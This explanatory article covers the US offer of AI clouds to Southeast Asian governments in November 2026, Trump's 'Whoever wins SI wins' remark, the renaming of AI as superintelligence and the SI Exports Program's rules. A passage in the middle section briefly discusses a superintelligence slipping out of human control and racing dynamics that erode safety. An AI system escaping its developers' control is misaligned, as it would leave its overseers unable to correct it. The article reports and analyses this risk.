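# Trump's November 2026 offer of US AI clouds to Southeast Asia

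## Trump's offer to Southeast Asia in November 2026

In November 2026 US President Donald Trump promoted American artificial intelligence (AI) to the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a bloc of 11 states, at a summit in Manila. On 18 November, the day Trump left, the White House announced plans for American companies to supply cloud computing to the Philippine and Malaysian governments and to equip a large data centre in Brunei. Tulsa Today's *Historic Economic Deals In Asia* (2026) reprints the announcement.

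The line "Whoever wins SI wins", often used about these sales, comes from Trump, who said it at a White House news conference in Washington on 20 November, after the trip, according to *Trump Has a Nasty Surprise for Big Tech* (2026) on RedState, a conservative news site. Three days later, Stan (2026) used it as the headline of an article on the cloud deals. SI stands for "superintelligence", which the Trump administration has used to mean AI in general since September 2026. Researchers use the word more narrowly, for AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, but the Manila deals concern AI in the everyday sense.

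### What a government gets when it buys an AI cloud

A data centre is a building, or a cluster of them, that houses computers called servers and the power supply, cooling and network cables that keep them running. A cloud is the computing power, storage and software that a provider's customers use over a network from these buildings. Anyone who keeps email or photographs with Google is using one. Most of this use has little to do with AI. Cloud services are still the main use of data centres in the United States, industry officials told the Associated Press (*Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*, WFTV).

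An AI cloud is a cloud service with AI chips and, usually, ready-to-use AI models. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the chips as high-performance processors for training and running AI models. Training means adjusting the millions or billions of numbers inside a model until it gives good answers, and running it means putting questions to the finished model. Both require an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and an AI chip does thousands of calculations at once where an ordinary processor does a few. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips. Companies that run cloud data centres on a very large scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

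A government could buy the chips and build its own data center, but the first obstacle is cost. The Brunei project alone comes to nearly $1 billion, in a country of fewer than half a million people. The chips also age fast, so the government would soon be paying for replacements. It would have to compete with technology companies for engineers and keep the machines busy day and night to justify the price. A hyperscaler spreads all of this over thousands of customers. The chips also come without models, and the companies behind the strongest American models do not let customers download them, so a government that wants those models has to use them through a company's cloud.

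The drawback is dependence on the provider and on the decisions of the provider's government. The term "sovereign cloud", which appears in both the Philippine and Malaysian announcements, reflects this concern. It means a cloud that keeps a state's data and operations under that state's law and control.

Selling a cloud to a foreign government often means putting servers in or near that country. In Bragg's (2026) Axios report, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, her colleague Ina Fried explains that even companies that build in the United States often need data centres elsewhere. They want a backup if one site fails and low latency, meaning a short delay between a request and its answer, and some countries' laws require them to process certain data inside the country or region. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas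 data centers* adds that American companies that could not build abroad might lose customers whose governments insist on keeping data at home. The need for overseas servers made Trump's remarks in Washington on 20 November awkward, because he also threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas.

### The Manila speech

Trump spoke on the evening of 17 November at the US-ASEAN Special Summit, a meeting and dinner held after ASEAN's own 49th summit closed. He spent less than 24 hours in the city, according to The Business Times' *Trump courts Asean leaders with minerals, energy, arms*.

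On AI, Trump said that the United States leads the world in SI and that "we have the world's most powerful SI ecosystem", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Pitches US Leadership In AI And Energy To Southeast Asian Leaders*. He offered to work with the countries at the meeting to develop the technology and draw economic growth from it, as Daily Tribune's *Trump touts 'biggest' US-Philippine trade deal, renews AI push* (2026) reports. He did not single anyone out, and the White House gave the details the next day.

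Trump said AI would create jobs, solve problems in science and medicine, and protect "our people, our security and our values". He told the leaders flatly that it would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The Daily Tribune also has a softer version, in which he attributed the comparison to what "they say" and added "We'll see". His one caution, quoted in HeadTopics' *Trump Reaffirms US Commitment to ASEAN Allies at Manila Summit* (2026), was "We have to be careful with it like everything else."

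AI was one of many things Trump promoted to the ASEAN governments. He urged them to develop critical minerals, rare earths and magnets, which are used in electric vehicles, wind turbines, weapons and semiconductors, including AI chips. He promoted American natural gas, which a new pipeline in Alaska is meant to bring to Pacific buyers. He also talked about closer defence cooperation with the Philippines, joint special forces training with Indonesia, and more than 22 new American plants for missiles and missile defences. The minerals and AI proposals are partly linked, because Washington wants the region both to supply materials for advanced technology and to buy the finished product.

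The next day, the White House put the whole package at more than $17 billion. Philippine Airlines' order for up to 20 Boeing aircraft makes up $12 billion of that, and loans for Philippine arms purchases account for another $2 billion or more. Although AI featured heavily in the rhetoric, the AI items with a stated price total only about $1.1 billion, nearly all of it for the Brunei data centre.

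Several of Trump's other claims that evening were overstated. He said that some $22 trillion had been invested in the United States since his return to office; The Business Times points out that the White House's own tracker showed $11.3 trillion. He presented the Alaska pipeline as backed by South Korea, while Seoul says it has made no final commitment. He said he had just signed a trade agreement with Thailand, but he and the Thai prime minister had signed only a joint statement that negotiations were substantially complete. The next morning he announced what he called the biggest trade deal ever between the United States and the Philippines, but the Philippine ambassador in Washington said nobody had signed anything.

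This is a reason to read the AI offer as an opening bid, though not as an empty one. Stan reached much the same view of the White House announcement, in which several of the technology items are intentions, negotiations or offers and only some are contracts. It was also unclear how long Trump could keep his promises. *Trump wants to make a pitch for the US in ASEAN* (See, 2026), a news analysis for Singapore's Straits Times, placed the visit at a turning point in his presidency, just after his party's heavy losses in the midterm elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress.

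### Two weeks of announcements

The offer was one of several US moves on AI within about two weeks, some of which worked against it.

- **16 November.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, filed a rule tightening control over advanced AI chips and over the use of those chips from abroad. BIS dated its own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a day earlier. The rule took effect on 19 November.
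- **17 November.** In Manila, Trump met the leaders of India, Japan and Australia, which together with the United States make up the Quad. It was the group's first such meeting in two years, according to The Business Times' *Trump meets regional allies in Manila ahead of China visit* (2026). He addressed the ASEAN leaders that evening.
- **18 November.** The White House announced the cloud projects in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Economic Deals for American Workers* (2026). Trump went on to Shenzhen in China for a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, and while in China he also met the Chinese and Russian presidents.
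- **20 November.** Back at the White House, he said "Whoever wins SI wins" and threatened the tax on overseas data centres.
- **23 November.** The US government blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company.
- **1 December.** The State Department gave a reassurance about the limits on data centres abroad.

When Trump offered to work with everyone at the table, BIS had just added licence requirements for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which are all ASEAN members, and to Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the reason as the risk that chips sold to these countries will be diverted to someone else. In practice, diverted chips mostly go to China. Within three days, Malaysia was therefore both made subject to the licence requirements and named as a government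 that will get an American AI cloud.

BIS presents the two policies as compatible. It says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business, but wants to prevent sensitive technology from being used against US security. In principle, the US can do both by selling to friendly countries and checking that they don't pass the technology on. The tax threat is harder to reconcile with these policies. Trump's stated reason for it was that China "will take all of them", meaning the data centres. He also said he had not yet mentioned the idea to his staff, and Bragg notes that only Congress has the constitutional power to impose federal taxes.

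### Why AI suppliers want Southeast Asia

The ASEAN states have nearly 700 million people, about twice the population of the United States. Many of their governments and companies are still choosing which systems to use. Moving records and software from one cloud to another is expensive, so a supplier that arrives early has a good chance of keeping its customers.

American cloud companies had moved into Southeast Asia long before the White House began to promote them there. By early 2026 hyperscalers had put more than $50 billion into data centres and cloud infrastructure across the region, according to Vietnam Investment Review, which draws on work by the Hinrich Foundation, a trade research group. The AI items from Manila total about $1.1 billion, although those are public contracts and the $50 billion is private investment.

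Malaysia is the fastest-growing data centre market in the region, and much of the growth is in Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore was the established hub, but it is short of land, water and energy, and in 2019 its government stopped approving new data centres. Johor had room and was close enough to serve the same customers with little extra delay. Vietnam, Thailand, the Philippines and Indonesia are now attracting large projects too, some of them from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

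Governments in the region have competed for this investment. Vietnam Investment Review lists some of the terms. Indonesia offers tax breaks of up to 20 years for foreign investment in AI and data centres. Thailand offers up to eight years of tax exemptions and lets foreigners fully own AI companies. Vietnam charges a corporate income tax of 10 per cent for the first 15 years, half the normal rate. Each concession makes sense for the country granting it, but a company that can choose among five eager countries has little reason to give much to any of them.

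Voters in the United States have turned against data centres, which gives companies another reason to build abroad. In 2026, voters favoured limiting development in 52 of 53 local and state ballot measures on the subject, according to figures from the elections site Ballotpedia cited by Bragg. A country offering a 20-year tax break looks attractive to a company that cannot get a site approved at home. Trump would rather American towns negotiate a share of the money and allow the data centres to be built.

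Export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, but until November 2026 the rules on renting them were much less clear. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies have been renting these chips in data centres outside China, including some in Southeast Asia. Technically this is the same service that a Philippine ministry would get from an American cloud. The customer sends work over a network to chips in someone else's building and gets the results back. Washington therefore wants to win customers in the region while cutting off Chinese companies' access to advanced chips there, often in the same data centres.

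ASEAN governments deal with both the US and China and show little sign of wanting to stop. China's premier, Li Qiang, was at the Manila summit promoting his country's trade with the bloc as Trump prepared to arrive. The Philippines is a US ally and one of the buyers in Trump's package, yet its finance secretary, Frederick Go, talked about AI investment without mentioning either country. He said the job was to bring the capital to the region "on terms that will serve our people", which he thought Southeast Asia could do only as a single market with common rules, payments and electricity. ASEAN governments planned to sign a first binding agreement on the digital economy in November 2026, covering payments, AI and the movement of data across borders. They have wanted a shared electricity grid for decades and are still working on it.

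## Who said "whoever wins SI wins", and what it claims

Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" at a news conference on 20 November. He spoke for just under 90 minutes, with Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio behind him, according to WFTV's *Trump says Putin wants to end war despite Russia rejecting Kushner’s claims*. His opening statement alone included asides on Iran, the Federal Reserve and his hopes of a Nobel Peace Prize, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

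Trump said the line while talking about data centres in the United States, where many towns have been refusing them. The Jakarta Post's *Trump vows to punish US firms building data centers abroad* (2026) quotes what he said next: "And you want to take advantage of the data centers. Make them pay you." He said communities should take the money, but "Don't shut them off." AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* has the same appeal with a word or two different. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) reports two local deals Trump described, one in which builders in Louisiana pay teachers $50,000 to get a project approved and another in which each resident of an unnamed place gets $10,000.

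In context, the line is an argument for American towns to approve a building project. Trump also mentioned the Manila deals at the same news conference, but according to a summary by tierneyrealnewsnetwork (2026), a pro-Trump newsletter, he listed aircraft, farm goods, energy and weapons, but no government clouds.

The link to Southeast Asia comes from The Next Web, the technology news site that Stan writes for. Its 23 November article on the cloud deals is titled "US will build 'Super Intelligence' clouds for the Philippines and Malaysia" on the page, but the title the site supplies for search results and social media is "'Whoever wins SI wins': Trump sells US AI clouds to Southeast Asia". Anyone who saw only the second title could reasonably think that Trump said the line while selling the clouds. An editor paired the line with the sales, though it is a fair guess at the thinking behind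 them.

Trump had already used a version of the line in September, when he told reporters at the Irish Open golf tournament that whoever wins at artificial intelligence wins in general, according to the Greek report *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ* from Reporter.gr. That weekend, xAI founder Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had supported slowing the improvement of AI models, and Trump blamed the warnings on unspecified "negative forces". *Donald Trump, delir pe tema inteligenței artificiale*, from Romania's Mediafax, quotes another version, in which Trump said the winner of the AI race wins everything and complained about a sinister conspiracy against AI and data centres. Both times, he was responding to people who wanted to slow or stop work on AI or data centres.

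### How "artificial" became "super"

Trump disliked the word "artificial" more than a year before he replaced it. At an AI summit in Washington in July 2025, he said "I can't stand it" and "It's not artificial. It's genius", according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). In September 2026 he chose "superintelligence" instead. He said "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake when it is amazing, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κάνει... rebranding στην AI και δοκιμάζει τον όρο «Υπερνοημοσύνη»*. He promised to make the change official at an event for America.gov, a federal website that uses AI to help people find government services, according to 72news.ru's *Трамп переименовал ИИ и сообщил, что Билл Гейтс его больше не боится*. The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) places the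 renaming at the UN General Assembly the same month.

Trump was choosing a more appealing name for AI during a public argument about whether the technology is dangerous. A researcher at Anthropic had just resigned, saying that his company and OpenAI were playing with people's lives. Bill Gates had warned on television that AI could help cause a billion deaths, a kind of fear that Trump called a fraud. Critics of the technology were already using the word "superintelligence". Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI* notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September too. Within a few weeks, Trump was using their word for the technology they wanted to outlaw to refer to all American AI.

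The tabloid article *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (RadarOnline, 2026) reports that an executive order told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. On 27 October he asked when The Wall Street Journal would adopt the new name, and promised to ban "AI" from official documents. In another post he said the White House considers people who still say "artificial intelligence" an "enemy". White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the government should use a name reflecting "the full promise and opportunities of this technology". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, now writes "SI" and explains in brackets that most people call it AI.

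Trump uses the term "SI" loosely. In early November he wrote that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" and would help states that want to get rich "by having them", where "them" can only mean data centres.

### The same sentence with two meanings

"Superintelligence" had a fairly exact meaning among researchers. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the usual term for such a machine with his 2014 book of that name. Trump's sense of SI also covers a program that helps a clerk in Manila sort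 permit applications, which is far less capable than the machine Good described.

If "SI" means AI in general, it covers chips, data centres, models and everything that people do with them, so it is hard to say what winning it would be. One country can design the best chips while another has more robots in its factories, and a third may get the most out of AI in its hospitals. The competition also has no end point, so "wins" can only mean "is ahead at the moment". The sentence then means only that a country which leads in an important technology will do well out of it, which is probably true and which few people would dispute.

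With the technical meaning, the sentence makes a much bolder claim. The first system of this kind becomes something like a finish line, and if Good was right about machines improving machines, whoever crosses it first may stay ahead permanently. Bostrom calls the possible result a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. But this reading assumes that whoever builds the system stays in control of it. If they don't, the winner may not be a country. Two days after Trump's news conference, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that assumption. He finds it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

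Trump almost certainly used "SI" to mean AI in general, since he had said nearly the same thing about "AI" before he changed the name. But the line gets its force from the other meaning of "SI", Good's machine. Building that machine could plausibly bring total victory, but selling office software and server racks is rather unlikely to. A listener who hears "SI" can confuse the two without noticing.

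### What the line leaves unsaid

Four words leave out most of an argument. Spelled out, it goes something like this:

1. Countries are in a race for AI, and somebody can win it.
2. Whoever gets ahead stays ahead.
3. Being ahead brings decisive economic or military power.
4. Selling American systems abroad helps the United States stay ahead.

The claim about selling comes from US policy, not from Trump's sentence. The White House set it out in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", the plan says, and will collect broad economic and military benefits. This is more careful than Trump's claim, because the winner is whoever has the biggest network of users and suppliers, not necessarily the cleverest model, and the prize is large but not everything. On this view, exports matter because foreign customers make the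 ecosystem bigger. The plan calls for selling the whole set of American AI products to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance", and warns that these countries will otherwise turn to America's rivals.

The best-known precursor of the line comes from President Vladimir Putin, who told students in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017 that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". This is the starkest version of the idea, but Putin concluded from it that nobody should have a monopoly of the technology, and he said Russia would share its knowledge if it came to lead. People who quote him usually leave this part out. Nine years later Russia is nowhere near the lead, so it has not had to act on that offer.

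#### Is anyone in a position to win?

The case for calling it a race is that two countries are well ahead of the rest, both governments treat AI as a source of national power, and each watches the other closely. Trump said on 20 November that the United States and China lead and "there really is no third place". The White House page *At Press Briefing, President Trump Touts Historic Wins for Americans* (2026) lists the administration's top priorities in a menu, with "Lead the World in SI" first, above the economy and national security.

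Xi Jinping rejects this view, at least in public. He told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", not "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His remarks don't prove that China isn't competing. A better objection is that nobody has said what would count as winning, rather than just being ahead, whereas the space race, which the Action Plan holds up as its model, had the goal of reaching the Moon.

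#### Does the lead last?

Trump's figures for the American lead vary. In September he put it at about a year, and on 20 November he claimed ten years in chipmaking (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*). Both figures could in principle be right, since chips and models are different things, though Nvidia's most advanced chips are mostly made in Taiwan. The best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest American ones, so if the United States does have a ten-year lead in chips, it has turned very little of it into a lead in models.

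A lead of months is also easy to lose. OpenAI showed its first "reasoning" model, o1, which works through a problem before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. R1 was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download the trained model and run it on their own computers. A company cannot take back a model released this way, so every country with enough computers can use it, whoever is ahead. Xi has been promoting open models. At a summit in New Delhi, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of large developing economies.

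The best reply to all this is a version of Good's argument. As AI systems do more of the work of building better AI systems, progress speeds up, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. A company six months ahead when that process begins could be much further ahead a year later, and no rival could catch up by copying last year's model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to continue at its present pace until AI reaches that point. If he is right, the past few years are a poor guide to how long a lead will last. He also says he worries that nobody is prepared for what follows.

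The evidence so far only weakly supports the claim about a lasting lead, but the case for it could become strong quite suddenly. That stronger case would apply to superintelligence in the technical sense, which is not what the Philippines is buying.

#### Does the leader get the power?

Senator Ted Cruz has made the economic case by pointing to the early internet. He says the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and that the American one is now more than 50 per cent larger because of technology and shale oil and gas. *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control* records the remarks, which Cruz made in support of light regulation. He has a point, since American companies got into the internet early and still take a large share of the profits. But shale has nothing to do with computers, and much of the gap disappears once economists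 allow for lower prices in Europe.

Other technologies went differently. Americans invented the microchip, but much of the manufacturing then moved to Asia, which Trump told the same news conference "was very destructive to our country". He also likes to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, which Britain started, but by 1900 the United States was making more goods than Britain. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that when a technology has uses everywhere, the country that gains most is the one that spreads it best through its economy, which need not be the one that invented it. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but America trained far more people to build and use machines, and pulled ahead.

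Some of the gains from leading in AI also go abroad. The bank UBS estimates, according to WFTV, that the largest technology companies may spend as much as $1.8 trillion on AI next year, mostly on data centres. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will add one percentage point to American growth in 2026, but only 0.2 points after subtracting imported chips and materials. The Goldman estimate covers building the data centres but not what people later do with them, so it is not conclusive, but it does show that a leading country can still pass much of the money on to foreign suppliers.

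The argument for the line is stronger for military power, because a short-lived advantage can decide a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says China's army wants AI so that it can decide and act before its adversaries do. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if a war happened during that time. But the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it still could not keep the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe.

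#### Does selling abroad protect the lead?

Foreign sales help pay for the next generation of chips and models. They also get engineers in other countries used to American tools, and customers who start with an American cloud tend to stay. Trump made a related point about China on 20 November, when he said he would allow it only older chips. If America won't sell to China, he said, "they'll make them themselves."

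But each chip in a foreign data centre is harder for Washington to monitor, and if a Chinese company ends up renting it, the sale has helped the rival. Trump also leaned against exports for much of that news conference. Besides threatening the tax on overseas data centres, he said that the United States would join a new AI project with Australia, India and Japan only "on a limited basis", because "We're keeping it in this country". Rainey took him to mean that the most advanced AI must stay in American hands. Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" on a day when he mostly wanted to keep the technology at home, which complicates its use as the slogan of an export drive.

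Southeast Asian governments may be wrong to worry about the race, since none of them will win it. They need reliable, affordable use of a system that is good enough for the job, and for most government work last year's model will do. *Rewriting ASEAN's AI order after the Nvidia scandal* (2026), an opinion article in The Jakarta Post, argues along these lines for Indonesia, where the value would lie in the applications that local companies build and what they learn from building them. The article also reports that after Washington tightened its export controls and blacklisted Megaspeed, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia while they dealt with compliance. Access may well matter more to these countries than supremacy, but for now the leading country can interrupt their access.

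### "It may be too super"

At the news conference where he talked about winning, Trump also said that the technology might need restraining. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said, so he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be, how they would work or when the two governments would negotiate them. KJZZ calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China.

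Trump's guardrails were less new than they sounded, because he had gone back and forth on the subject all year. In May, on the way home from an earlier meeting with Xi, he said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he told reporters "guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi*. By the morning of their Washington summit on 24 September, he expected none. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as writing that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that "That is China's position also". Days later he signed an agreement with the heads of the largest technology companies that provides for internal monitoring of models, independent audits and safety committees on company boards. He tried out the "too super" joke at a rally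 in Arizona on 14 October, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. On 19 November, the day before he announced the guardrails, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement. Such an agreement would go further than the understanding President Joe Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

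*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and the more safety it has skipped, the likelier a disaster. Much depends on enmity, which is how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be compared with the disaster. If the two look equally bad, a team that is behind has nothing to lose by skipping safety. The less the teams mind losing to one another, the more care they take. Someone who sincerely thinks that "whoever wins SI wins" is near the dangerous, high-enmity end of this scale.

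The United States and the Soviet Union each thought the other's victory would be a catastrophe, yet they agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground and in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Those agreements left neither side clearly behind, and each could check on the other from a distance. AI is harder to check because satellite images can show a data centre but not what the chips inside are doing.

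This suggests which guardrails could survive alongside the race. Trump and Xi can both promise to keep humans in charge of weapons without either falling behind in building models, although the promise would be a military disadvantage if, as Liao says, armies want AI for its speed. They could also warn each other about accidents, or both try to keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists. But a limit on how fast companies develop stronger models would directly affect who wins, and Trump has refused one every time anyone has proposed it. He told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing "at least on a minimal basis", in the Reuters version carried by HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions.

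## How the US exports a complete AI system

Full-stack export means selling foreign customers a single package with everything needed to run AI, from the chips to the program that a civil servant uses. "Stack" is engineers' slang for layers of technology that each rely on the one below. The US government promotes these sales through the SI Exports Program, its main attempt to act on the idea that foreign customers help keep America ahead. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration (ITA), which helps American companies sell abroad, runs the programme.

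### The five layers

Trump defined the package in Executive Order 14320, which he signed on 23 July 2025. The Federal Register published the text as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The examples in the last column below are for an imaginary tax office that wants a program to answer taxpayers' questions.

| Layer | What it includes | At the tax office |
|---|---|---|
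| Hardware and infrastructure | AI chips, servers, data centre storage, networking, cloud services | The machines that run the program and the network that reaches them |
| Data | Pipelines that collect and clean data, and systems for labelling it | Tax rules and old questions, sorted by subject |
| Models | Trained AI models and the systems around them | The model that drafts an answer |
| Security | Protection of models and systems against theft, tampering and break-ins | Checks that stop one taxpayer from seeing another's file |
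| Applications | Software for a particular job, such as teaching, farming or government administration | The chat window on the office's website |

The list doesn't include electricity. Companies may describe energy and fibre-optic connections in their proposals but don't have to, so a country could buy all five layers and still lack the power to run them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has pointed to a separate $1.5 billion US investment platform for energy infrastructure in the Indo-Pacific, according to the Daily Tribune's *US vows stronger US-ASEAN partnership* (2026).

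Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes the package offered by Salesforce, an American business software company. It includes Salesforce's Hyperforce cloud on US infrastructure, with data management by Informatica. On top of these run Salesforce's own xGen models, other companies' models, and Agentforce, a platform for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Most of these products are Salesforce's own. The programme calls a group of sellers a "consortium", but it sets no minimum number of members and lets one company cover several layers.

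Selling chips alone is simpler, but the buyer still has to find a data centre, models, software and people who can make them work together. In the same month as the Manila summit, the Commerce Department agreed to let American companies export tens of billions of dollars of advanced semiconductors to Qatar (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

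A full-stack package can be much like an ordinary cloud contract. A hyperscaler that rents out its own cloud can already supply most of the five layers without a government programme, and the package may contain that same cloud. Under the programme, American officials also check the package, recommend it to foreign governments and may help to finance it.

To qualify as "full-stack," a consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but customers don't have to buy all of them.

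### From Executive Order 14320 to the SI Exports Program

The order gave Commerce 90 days to set up the programme. The department announced the American AI Exports Program on the 90th day, 21 October 2025. At that point it was only requesting public comments on which regions to favour, what support to offer and how to handle international standards, according to the law firm Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* (2025). The International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* page says Commerce extended the comment period in November at companies' request.

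Companies could not apply until 1 April 2026, more than eight months after Trump signed the order. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) called the rollout delayed and sometimes confused. The Commerce Department had 78 applications when the window closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). It had planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide within 60 days after that, so even a complete application filed on the last day was due an answer by about 19 September. Commerce named the first 33 packages on 16 November.

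By then, the American AI Exports Program had become the American SI Exports Program, after Trump replaced "artificial" with "super". The programme's five layers stayed the same. The office that receives applications, formerly the National AI Center, became the National SI Center. The International Trade Administration's web page *National SI Center* (2026) describes the office as the main national gateway for selling the technology abroad. Commerce now uses "SI" even in the title of the 2025 order, according to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

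In 2026, Commerce wrote the program's rules, chose the first packages and created a second way to take part. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (March 2026) distinguishes "pre-set" consortia, which keep a complete package permanently on offer, from "on-demand" consortia, which form for a single deal and supply only the layers it needs. The 33 consortia are all pre-set. Applications for on-demand deals opened on 30 November.

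This second route departs from Trump's order, which required every proposal to include the full stack. A group of companies can now ask for the same government help to sell only servers to a foreign ministry.

Southeast Asia also came into the programme during the year. On 20 May, ASEAN's digital ministers met American officials and companies in Singapore for the first ASEAN-US ministerial meeting on AI. VietnamPlus' *US, ASEAN hold first ministerial meeting on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they discussed how the exports programme could support the development of AI policy in ASEAN states. In July, Rubio wrote that the region would be a key focus. The order provides for this policy support by making the secretary of state responsible for encouraging rules abroad that suit the use of American AI, so governments that accept the help are getting it from the seller's side.

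### How a deal is meant to work

A deal starts with a proposal from a consortium of companies. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the rules for the first 33 consortia. Each needs a lead company, called the "anchor member", which must be American and have no foreign parent. In each layer of the AI system, the company that supplies the largest share by value must belong to the consortium. The proposal must name at least one country or region as its market, explain who will build, own and operate the system, and identify the foreign competition, but it does not have to name a customer.

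Many of the rules are meant to keep China out. The International Trade Administration bars any company that comes from a "country of concern", a category in US law that includes China, or is majority-owned by such a country or its nationals. The bar applies to members, subcontractors and the local partners that install and maintain the system. A Southeast Asian government therefore cannot use a local technology company for the package if the company's majority owner is Chinese.

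The owner of an AI model must be at least 51 per cent American. As an exception, a consortium can include a foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download, if a qualifying American company installs, adapts, secures and supports it. No Chinese model qualifies, so a customer who wants DeepSeek's R1 will have to download it without US government support.

The hardware has its own 51 per cent test, which measures how much of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. Suppose the hardware in a package costs $100 million, of which $70 million goes on servers with chips made in Taiwan. If American factories account for 30 per cent of the value of those servers, they contribute $21 million. The remaining $30 million of equipment would then have to be entirely American-made for the package to reach 51 per cent. Commerce can still accept a package that falls short, and one that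 passes is not guaranteed a place.

A foreign company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the model only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its home country. A Malaysian model, for example, could go into a package for Malaysia but not one for Thailand. Under the rules, such a company is a "National Champion Enterprise". The administration is also reportedly planning a separate list with a similar name, "AI National Champions", of more than 25 companies, possibly including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI.

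#### Who chooses the packages

The secretary of commerce decides, after consulting the State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy Departments and the White House science office. The test is whether a package serves the US national interest, and officials weigh four things:

- whether the proposal follows the programme's rules
- whether it advances the aims of the executive order, which are to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on rivals' technology
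- whether it is safe for national security, including who will use the technology and for what
- whether its cybersecurity matches American standards or something comparable.

These don't include price or performance, which a customer would probably ask about first. Officials do not score or rank the packages, and they can approve any number of them. A place on the list therefore means that Washington is content for a foreign government to buy the package, but it isn't evidence that the package is good value or the best of the 33.

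#### Who pays and who helps

The approved packages go on what Commerce calls a menu, which American commercial diplomats show to foreign governments and companies. The diplomats can also introduce the sellers to ministers and lobby for them when they compete for a particular deal. Several other agencies can help if the buyer needs money. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, names the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Trade and Development Agency.

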